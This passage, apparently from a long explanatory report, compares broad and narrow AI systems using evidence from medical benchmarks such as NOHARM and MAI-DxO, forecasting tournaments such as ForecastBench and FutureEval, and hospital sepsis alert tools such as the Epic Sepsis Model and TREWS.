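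These rankings don't show what medical training adds, because the models differ in many other ways. Comparing a medical model with the general model it was built from, or with a close relative of that general model, is more informative. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) made such comparisons in a test of 61 models on 30 sets of medical tasks. Its win rate measures how often a model does better than the others, averaged over the tasks.

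| Medical model | General counterpart | Type of task | General win rate | Medical win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Checkable answers | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Checkable answers | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| Baichuan M3 | Qwen3 235B | Checkable answers | 0.603 | 0.598 |
| Baichuan M3 | Qwen3 235B | Open-ended answers | 0.516 | 0.568 |

Medical training helped in three of these four comparisons. On open-ended tasks, it put Baichuan M3 ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but behind GPT-5.2 at 0.639. AI models marked the open-ended answers, so these figures have the same weakness as the NYU team's HealthBench scores.

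The two studies are compatible. Medical training can improve a general model, and a stronger general model can still outperform the medically trained one. Like the hospital's letter-summariser, though, the medical version may retain whatever else the general model learned.

### Knowing the facts but not applying them

Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 classify the main cause of failure in the 100 lowest-scoring cases for each of several leading models. In 35–48% of these cases, the model had not adapted its medical knowledge to the patient's circumstances. In another 22–32%, it had applied a guideline too broadly. Missing knowledge and invented facts each accounted for at most about 8%.

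Suppose a patient mentions kidney disease in a message and then asks what to take for a painful knee. Ibuprofen is a common treatment for knee pain but can damage the kidneys. As with the car wash question, a model may have learned both facts and still recommend ibuprofen.

The percentages describe only the worst answers, and an AI model assigned the causes, so they don't show how often this mistake happens in practice. A separate experiment gives them some support. When Yan and colleagues let models look up medical sources for cases from January 2026, the score of the small model Qwen3-14B rose from 8.7% to 15.5%. GPT-5.2's score rose only from 36.8% to 37.2%, which suggests that a lack of medical facts was not its main problem.

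Even the best models often gave advice without asking for missing information. This could matter more in practice than in the benchmark, because Yan and colleagues kept only cases that contained more than half the information needed to answer. For example, a doctor asking whether a patient can go home may not mention that the home has stairs.

### Harm from what the advice leaves out

The NOHARM benchmark measures how much harm could result if a doctor followed a system's advice exactly. Wu and colleagues based it on 100 written consultations between primary care doctors and specialists at Stanford, and added 1,000 variants with changes that should not affect the advice. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions. For each action, they judged whether its benefits outweighed its harms and how badly a patient could be harmed if the doctor wrongly took or omitted it.

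In the melanoma case, GPT-5.5 advised holding off on the next dose and urgently referring the patient to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction. The benchmark treats this as the weaker answer. Harmful recommendations like this one were less common than omissions, which made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

A revised version from 2026 covers 20 language models and four medical retrieval products. Their advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The marking was strict, since actions that an answer only implied often counted as omissions.

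The four medical products had the lowest error rates, and irrelevant changes to a case affected them less than they affected the general models. AMBOSS (2026), which makes one of the products, names OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask and Glass Health as others in the test. ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* reports that the two kinds of system were close in an earlier version of the benchmark, with AMBOSS's product at 62.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 59.9%.

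Some of this advantage may come from good instructions. When Wu and colleagues told the systems to give complete recommendations, the general models improved and the medical products got worse, probably because the medical products' makers had already given them detailed instructions. The medical products did better in either case. This supports the preprint's finding that companies can improve a broad model by narrowing its task and sources. It also counts against a simple rule that the more general product gives better advice.

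Strict marking may not explain all the omissions. In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five deliberately difficult cases. The models met 80–90% of the least important criteria but only 32–42% of the critical ones, and all three failed the same 55 of the 108 critical criteria. Five cases are too few to show how common such gaps are.

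A system could reduce omissions by recommending every test that might help, but the extra tests would cost money. NOHARM asked its raters to ignore financial costs. Joel Selanikio, a pediatrician who likes OpenEvidence, told Spichak that following all its recommendations for every patient would be "a huge waste of resources".

### Letting the system choose what to find out

In most of these tests, the question already contains the facts. Microsoft's MAI-DxO has to gather them itself, and each medical test it orders has an estimated cost. The system is a scaffold that has AI play a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses and challenge one another. It first decides what to ask about the patient's history and examination, then orders tests and uses the results to revise its hypotheses before ordering more, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like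 a doctor* (2026). Microsoft's 2025 tests used general models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, according to Ticong (2025), in *Microsoft’s Medical AI Redefines Diagnostics*.

The main study, published in *Science* in October 2026, tested Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO on 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, gives the results. MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of cases. General physicians found it in 22% without reference materials and in 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On a separate set of emergency department cases, the tool scored 80% and physicians 47%.

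The physicians' scores depend heavily on the test conditions. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that 21 generalists scored 19.9% in an earlier version of the test, without access to search engines, textbooks or colleagues. Letting doctors look things up in the 2026 study narrowed the gap but did not close it. In a hospital, specialists or a team would usually handle the hardest cases, and the study did not compare the system with them. The emergency cases seem a fairer test for generalists, and the gap was smaller on those cases.

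Rare diseases are a good test of breadth, because the doctor may not know which specialty the case belongs to. A generalist has limited knowledge of each field, and a specialist may not think of a disease from another one. MAI-DxO can draw on knowledge of all the specialties, so its scores support the premise that broad knowledge helps with open-ended questions. But the task is narrower than advising on a patient's care, because each case has one expected diagnosis and the system doesn't have to work out what the patient would want done.

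The scaffold also manages testing costs better than a simple instruction to be thorough. It weighs the likely value of each test against its price, and 박 reports that this cut estimated testing costs to between a third and a half of those of existing systems. These costs were simulated, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft plans to study the system at a Boston hospital.

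### Doctors with reference works or a general model

None of these tests includes a truly narrow system, such as MYCIN or a sepsis score. Those systems could not take most of the questions as input, which is some evidence that open-ended advice needs a broad system. A fairer test would compare doctors using narrow tools with doctors using a general adviser.

Wu and colleagues came close to this in a randomised experiment with 101 generalist physicians, who each wrote plans for six of the NOHARM cases. They could use internet searches and medical reference works but no AI for two cases, GPT-5.4 for another two, and anything they liked for the last two. Their plans scored higher when they had access to AI. General knowledge and ordinary reference works therefore didn't match the help of a broad model, at least on questions that these doctors would normally send to a specialist. The experiment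 had no group with risk scores or other narrow programs, so a good set of those might help as much.

The improvement was modest, and the physicians still scored below many AI systems working alone. Those who used GPT-5.4 sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added all its suggestions to their plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4. The physicians and the model missed different things, so even a broad model's advice benefited from a person's knowledge.

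Better plans may not make patients healthier. Ghassemi told Spichak that there is too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patient outcomes. Testing this requires trials with real patients, such as one researchers ran in Kenyan clinics.

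## Live forecasting tournaments

In live tournaments, forecasters predict outcomes that nobody yet knows, such as whether a ceasefire will last until March. They also have to decide for themselves what to look up, whereas an exam question, even a new one, has a known answer and usually comes with the facts needed to reach it. A language model can't have memorised the outcome, and a fluent style won't improve its score. This makes forecasting a clean test of whether broad knowledge helps a system judge what will happen.

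The usual measure is again the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

Superforecasters are the human standard. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues gave this name to roughly the most accurate 2% of volunteers in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence agency began sponsoring in 2011. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project, now sells superforecasters' predictions.

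### ForecastBench

ForecastBench gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, who work on it at the Forecasting Research Institute, describe its two kinds of question in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from templates and time series such as stock prices. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots over 30 days than its average for the past year. The other half are "market" questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would kill or injure at least 100 uniformed personnel by the end of September 2025. Many market questions are about one-off events, for which nobody has a table of past cases.

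In autumn 2025, superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best language model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend and expected models to catch up around November 2026. In July 2026, a few months before that date, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, which means that two equally accurate forecasters would often differ by this much through luck. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before.

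Cassi's system is a scaffold around several language models. It first breaks a question into smaller ones and writes search queries. For the question about India and Pakistan, these might cover the casualties so far and any talks between the two governments. The system then retrieves recent material and discards what is irrelevant or out of date. Several models make forecasts from the rest, and another examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

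Other leading systems have a similar design. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander says they usually combine a frontier model with a program that leads it through a long research process. Their task is narrow, since they only output probabilities, but their knowledge is as broad as any chatbot's.

### FutureEval

The forecasting website Metaculus has compared AI systems, which it calls bots, with people since 2024 in a series now named FutureEval. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, ten professional forecasters with strong records on the site answered 99 of the bots' questions. One question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The forecasters had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on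 other questions.

On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score against the professionals is:

*100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)*

If the bots assign an event a probability of 0.7, the professionals assign it 0.8 and the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or about −13. A score of zero is a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average scores for each season in which the two teams competed.

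| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant lead for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In mid-2025, the bots typically gave the true outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did. By summer 2026, the figure was 99.7%. The p-value for the 2026 result was 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time.

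A near tie in such a small sample doesn't prove that the teams are equal. The near tie also depends on choosing the best bots, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring.

### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the matter, disputed the July announcement. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters' scores on ForecastBench come from a single round in July 2024. Cassi has never answered those questions, so the comparison depends on an estimate of how hard each question was. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better. The Forecasting Research Institute had itself warned that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

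FutureEval avoids these problems because its professionals answer the same new questions as the bots and can talk to one another. Its 2026 results still showed almost no gap between the two groups. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's reports that its professionals led "by a large margin", but this was no longer true in 2026. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), although he now works with an AI forecasting company. But FutureEval's questions resolve within months, so they provide little evidence about forecasts for the next decade.

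The more awkward objection is that a system can score well by copying market prices, which are in effect the crowd's probabilities. On ForecastBench, the better-equipped systems receive each market question's price from ten days before forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between these prices and GPT-4.5's forecasts.

Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst, compared 527 entries with the market price in *The Copier Line* (2026) and found that 442 were significantly less accurate. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. This comparison is slightly harsh on entrants because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which is better than the older price they saw. But 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying the older price.

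Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, each in a separate test without the correction. Omitting the correction seems fair because other people had singled them out before Dominus's analysis. Copying is therefore unlikely to explain Cassi's score, although it may explain much of weaker systems' scores. When ForecastBench's own test models were not given a price, they did little better than always answering 50%.

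A one-line program that repeats the market price would have beaten most of the leaderboard without any knowledge of the world. This extremely narrow tool works because thousands of traders have already put what they know into the price. As with MYCIN and its doctors, the people supply the broad knowledge. The program would be useless for questions that no market covers, and markets cover few of the decisions that a hospital or ministry faces.

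### Where breadth improves a forecast

Broad knowledge from training is not enough to make a good forecaster. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no search tools and no access to market prices. On events after the training data ended, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better). Giving every question the same probability, equal to the share of questions that resolved "yes", would have scored 0.216. The newer versions of Claude did no better than the older ones.

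Models forecast better when they can search for current information. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) asked eight recent models 287 questions as if the date were 1 July 2026, both without search and with search limited to material published before then. They scored the models on an index converted from the Brier score, where always saying 0.5 scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Search improved every model's score, raising GPT-6 Astra from 54.3 to 58.4 and Kimi K3 from 51.4 to 57.2. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best without search, at 55.0, but it read less than one page per question when it could search and gained only 2.4 points. On the 54 questions that also had a Polymarket price, all eight models did worse than the market when they couldn't search, but with search six of them came close to it or beat it.

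This was a test on past events, so the models may have seen some later information, although the results were similar when they could read only an archive saved before July. Metaculus' *FutureEval* gives similar evidence from live questions. Winning bots used about 1.7 separate research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the others. A good scaffold helped about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, but it could not make a weak model match the best. Apparently, a forecaster needs a broad model to make sense of news on any subject, but once it has one, more reading helps more than more stored knowledge.

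How much reading helped the models depended on the subject. On geopolitical questions, they gained little or got worse, perhaps because much of the coverage consists of commentators making competing predictions. They also repeated errors that everyone shared, such as overestimates of a film's box-office opening. On weather questions, their average score with search was 49.8, no better than always forecasting a probability of 0.5. Nobody entered a narrow weather model in that test, but the success of such models suggests one would have been the better choice for questions about the next few days.

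In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field and found no good evidence that language models extend long series of numbers more accurately than specialised models do. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the language model from several forecasting systems, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. ForecastBench's dataset questions partly involve extending such series. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that these questions test prediction of a few specific series more than general judgement. A time-series model with no concept of a riot could estimate whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their average.

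Xu and colleagues expect language to help most when news has not yet affected the numbers. A government may announce a tariff weeks before any price changes, and a model given only prices cannot anticipate it. *LGB+* (2026), a comparison of economic forecasting methods, gives some support to this view. It reports that most statistical models that did well before the COVID-19 pandemic struggled afterwards, and vice versa. When policy changed how the economy behaved, professional forecasters had an advantage because they could draw more broadly on judgement and current information. Richens and Everitt's theorem is about this kind of distribution shift.

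Language models can now estimate economic indicators about as well as professional forecasters. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) spent six months having four models with web search estimate 16 American indicators every hour until the official figures came out. GPT-5 tied with the consensus of economists surveyed by Bloomberg on a score that gives more weight to figures that move share prices. In simulated betting on GDP and unemployment, several models were competitive with the regional Federal Reserve banks' estimates, including the Atlanta bank's GDPNow, which comes from a statistical model of official data. On these two indicators, then, several general models did about as well as tools built for the purpose. Results for individual indicators varied widely.

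Broad knowledge can be uneven, as forecasts of armed conflict show. VIEWS, a narrow system, applies machine learning to structured data to predict battle deaths by country up to three years ahead, according to PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that developed it with Uppsala University. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) tested GPT-4 on monthly forecasts. Retrieved information reduced its average error from 218 deaths to 94 for Israel and from 176 to 97 for Iran. For Ethiopia, Sudan and Somalia, it made no difference or increased the error.

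Press coverage may explain part of this. *Invisible Conflicts* found that, across 22 countries, English-language media published 224 times as many articles per violent event about the most covered conflict zone as about the least covered one. For active conflicts that received little coverage, GPT-4o and a Llama model predicted escalation almost every time. Newer models may do better, but they still lack information about events that nobody reported. A system fitted to counts of past violence has a partial advantage, although researchers compile many of those counts from news reports too.

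### People forecasting with an assistant

In decision support, a person sees the machine's forecast and then makes a judgement of their own. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested whether this improves accuracy. In November 2023, 991 people predicted six numbers for the end of the year, including the exchange rate of the rouble and how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. Schoenegger and colleagues randomly gave each person one of three assistants:

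- GPT-4 Turbo, with instructions to reason like a superforecaster;
- GPT-4 Turbo, with instructions to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened before;
- an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

People with the good assistant made errors 24% smaller than those with the older model, and people with the deliberately bad assistant made errors 28% smaller. The difference between the two assistants could easily be due to chance. One question, about the Bitcoin network's computing power, strongly affected this result. Without it, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%.

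Surprisingly, the assistant helped people a lot even though it was a bad adviser. When Schoenegger and colleagues asked it directly, its forecast for migrant arrivals was nearly six times too high. But someone who doesn't know whether the Bitcoin network performs trillions or quintillions of calculations per second may be wrong by a factor of a million. The assistant's broad knowledge gave such people a rough idea of the scale. The experiment therefore shows that general knowledge helps people who know little about a question, but not that a conversation with GPT-4 would help an expert or that people could tell good advice from bad.

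A smaller study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), examined how people use a language model's advice. People in Berkeley each forecast ten Polymarket questions, working in teams of three but entering individual forecasts. Some teams could consult a language model, and Ming sorted their members into three groups by how they used it.

| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score × 100 |
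|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Went back and forth with the model, adding ideas | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The 42 people with a model scored about 13.6 on average, only slightly better than people without one. The nine who used the model to check a guess scored worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. They seem to have taken the model's reply as confirmation and become too confident.

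The nine best participants did slightly better than any of the models alone. Ming's notes suggest that the person thought about what might upset the expected course of events while the model handled the data. If this holds up, people can supply some considerations the model misses, even when the model has broader knowledge. But Ming formed the groups after watching people work, and nine people are too few for firm conclusions. People who were good at seeing other points of view were more accurate with a model, while intelligence made no measurable difference.

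### From a good probability to a good decision

More accurate forecasts don't always lead to better results. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a study of bakeries in which AI support improved forecasts of the next day's sales and reduced waste, but total sales fell, possibly because the bakeries baked too close to the forecast. If a missed sale costs €2 and an unsold loaf costs €1, a bakery should bake enough to meet demand on two days out of three, and so expect leftover bread more often than not. As with Pauker and Kassirer's treatment threshold, the forecast is useful only if someone has worked out the losses from each kind of mistake.

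Somebody also has to choose the question. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that language models did this poorly in the company's own trials. They wrote questions that relied on non-existent data, left it unclear what would count as a "yes", and missed the political context that would have made a question useful. Wang and colleagues had more success with an automated system that wrote 254 of their 287 questions, although people did some of the work by hand. The system looked for widely followed events, such as company earnings and central bank decisions. It did not have to find out what a particular minister was unsure about, which is a large part of an adviser's job and requires knowing the minister as well as the subject.

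Language models may also be worse at advising what to do than at forecasting what will happen. An accurate forecast that a ceasefire will collapse doesn't give a mediator a way to save it. IFIT (2026), an institute that works on conflict resolution, scored six language models on their advice in this field. The average score was 37.1 out of 100, up from 26.7 a year earlier, and the best model, ChatGPT, scored 47.0. Unlike Brier scores, which compare forecasts with actual outcomes, these scores depend on IFIT's view of good practice.

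Decision-makers could instead ask for forecasts of what will happen under each policy, but these are easy to misread. Suppose a mayor evacuates a city before severe storms but not before mild ones. A severe storm has a 0.2 chance of killing more than 100 people if the city evacuates and a 0.4 chance if it doesn't. A mild storm has a 0.01 chance. A forecaster who doesn't yet know how bad the next storm will be should answer 0.2 for "if the mayor evacuates" and 0.01 for "if the mayor does not". Both answers are correct, but comparing them could suggest that evacuation makes a disaster 20 times as likely. The mayor needs to know that evacuating before a severe storm cuts the risk from 0.4 to 0.2, and a forecaster can score well without that causal knowledge.

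Tournaments can't easily check such forecasts either. The mayor will choose only one option, so nobody can score the forecast for the other. Randomised trials partly solve this problem because they assign the treatment by chance and measure outcomes in both groups. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that superforecasters were more accurate than biosecurity and virology experts at predicting the results of one such trial, which tested whether language models help people with laboratory work. Forecasters also estimated that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, a large human-caused disease outbreak would be twice as likely. Nobody can score that estimate unless a trial finds such an improvement, and even then a single year with or without an outbreak would barely test it.

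## Narrow clinical alerts observed in hospitals

Sepsis forecasts turn out right or wrong within hours or days, and hospital staff act on them as they arrive. Hundreds of American hospitals have used them for years, so there is a long record of how a narrow tool performs when mistakes can be fatal.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic, a company that makes medical record software, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Epic's record software serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to a company figure in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024). The sepsis model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The inputs come from the patient's record and include age, laboratory results, radiology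 and medication. The model calculates a new score every 15 or 20 minutes.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes the alerts used at two emergency departments in Houston. When a doctor or nurse opened the chart of a patient with a sepsis score of 6 or more, a pop-up interrupted them. The model could not order tests or drugs itself.

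In the first large test by outsiders, Epic's sepsis model performed worse than the company had reported. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model's scores from 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.63. Epic's own figure was 0.76, according to Tech Brew's *Study disease-flagging medical algorithm performs substantially worse reported* (2021). The model raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only about 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. It found just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time. Epic replied that the researchers had left out the local testing and tuning that hospitals should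 do first.

The alerts also tended to come late. In Houston, half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

### A doctor's suspicion as an input

The model's inputs included antibiotics. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and a pop-up warns the doctor about sepsis. The warning may well be correct, but it adds nothing to what the doctor already suspected.

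*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the sepsis model's accuracy came from doctors. It used data from 77,582 hospital stays and removed, in stages, the scores that came too late to help.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient left | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
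| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order that suggested sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders in the last row are for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a test for lactate, a substance in the blood that rises in severe illness. Before doctors placed one of these orders, the model ranked patients no better than chance. In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors placed an order before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

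Kamran and colleagues suspect the antibiotic input, but it may be only part of the explanation. The AUROC was 0.55 before any order for antibiotics or fluids and only 0.49 before any order for a blood culture or lactate test. Doctors usually order these tests when something worries them, so the mere existence of a result can reveal their suspicion. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders. Its AUROC was 0.60 before patients met the criteria and 0.51 before the first order. Leaving out the orders made the model less dependent on doctors but did not let it detect sepsis before they did.

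The training data had a related flaw. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified past sepsis cases from billing codes and set the start of each case at the time clinicians intervened. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognize sepsis. Patients whose sepsis they never recognized could count as healthy in the training data.

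To identify these mistakes, someone has to know why doctors prescribe antibiotics and how hospitals write their bills. The designers can then remove an input or redefine the outcome, and the finished tool does not need to contain that knowledge, as with the readmission score. People can also find the problem without understanding its cause by testing the model only on scores from before treatment, as Kamran and colleagues did.

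### Version 2

Epic released a redesigned model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees and uses 66 features, which its developers selected from 900 candidates, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). The model also uses Sepsis-3, an international definition based on signs of infection and failing organs. Epic said this definition did not exist when it developed the first model, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Hospitals can now adjust the model to fit their own past patients.

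Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems that had all made this adjustment. For each system, they chose the alert threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Alert threshold | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
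|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Version 2 did better than the original at every site. Its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the doctor's first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the kind of test the first version had failed. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the later one included everyone who came to the emergency department. Many of these people went home within hours and were probably easy to rank as low risk, and even the first version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 in this population. Still, version 2's better results at the same sites suggest that better design and local fitting can fix much of this failure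 without a broad model.

In this study, a case counted as sepsis only if someone had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. The results therefore excluded patients whose sepsis nobody noticed, although they might have benefited most from an alert.

### Why most alerts are false

The last column of the table is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who develop the condition. It depends heavily on how common the condition is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a tool flags 80% of those 50 and 10% of the other 950.

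| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |

The tool flags 40 patients correctly and 95 wrongly, so its positive predictive value is 40/135, or about 30%. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same tool would flag 16 of them and 98 others, and the value would fall to 14%. This is why MetroHealth had a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common, even though MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the four systems.

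A positive predictive value of 30% can be acceptable. By Pauker and Kassirer's rule, a doctor should act on a modest probability if acting does little harm and missing the disease does a lot. Checking 135 patients to find 40 with sepsis may be a good use of a nurse's time. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work that suggests aiming for 60%, to balance missed cases against staff fatigue. To reach 60% in the example while still catching 40 cases, a tool could raise only 27 false alerts, which means raising no alert for 97% of the patients without sepsis. A broader model would achieve this only if its extra knowledge helped it better distinguish patients with sepsis from those without.

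Counting patients also understates the burden on staff, because one patient can trigger many alerts. Wong and colleagues estimated that hospitals would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis in the next 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 at three hospitals near Boston, without local adjustment or showing the scores to staff. They found six false alerts for every true one when counting by patient, and 24 when counting by prediction.

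Hospitals often mute alerts for a few hours after one fires. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They think false alarms early in a patient's stay muted later alerts that would have been correct. Wong and colleagues still recommend muting because it greatly reduced the number of alerts, although it could not make the remaining ones more accurate. A hospital could instead send alerts to a nurse who examines the patient and decides whether to call a doctor.

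### TREWS

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, is also a narrow sepsis tool. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* explains that the system learned from five years of records from three hospitals. It distinguishes several forms of sepsis and accounts for other illnesses that can look like sepsis. After feedback from staff, the developers changed the version at one hospital to raise an alert only after a sign of organ trouble. This reduces the warning time in order to avoid false alarms.

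TREWS also prompts staff to record whether they agree with each alert. Over two years at five hospitals, they evaluated 89% of its 31,591 alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. The system caught 82% of sepsis cases. The 38% is not directly comparable with Epic's figures, because the studies identified sepsis differently and the staff who confirmed these cases had already seen the alert.

The main study of patient outcomes, by Adams and colleagues (2022), analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged. Patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the alert promptly, a figure that CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* also gives. However, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) judged the study to be at serious risk of confounding, so another factor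 may explain both the prompt response and the lower mortality.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose 1,000 patients have obvious sepsis and 10% of them die, while another 1,000 have puzzling symptoms and 20% of them die. Doctors respond promptly to 70% of the obvious cases and 40% of the puzzling ones. Even if a prompt response makes no difference to anyone, the results will be as follows:

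| Response | Obvious cases | Puzzling cases | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 700 | 400 | 70 + 80 = 150 | 13.6% |
| Slow | 300 | 600 | 30 + 120 = 150 | 16.7% |

Mortality could be 18% lower in the prompt group only because more of its cases were obvious. Adams and colleagues adjusted their estimate for recorded differences between patients, but records may not show how obvious a case looked to the doctor at the bedside. Prompt treatment of sepsis probably saves lives, but every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the study cannot show how many would have died without TREWS.

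A study of Advance Alert Monitor, a narrow tool that predicts when patients on ordinary wards will deteriorate, did include a group without alerts. Taj and colleagues describe how 19 hospitals introduced the tool at different times, so researchers could compare hospitals using it with those that had not started. Among patients whose scores were high enough for an alert, 30-day mortality was 16% lower where the tool was in use. This is better evidence that a tool helped, though other differences between the hospitals could have contributed.

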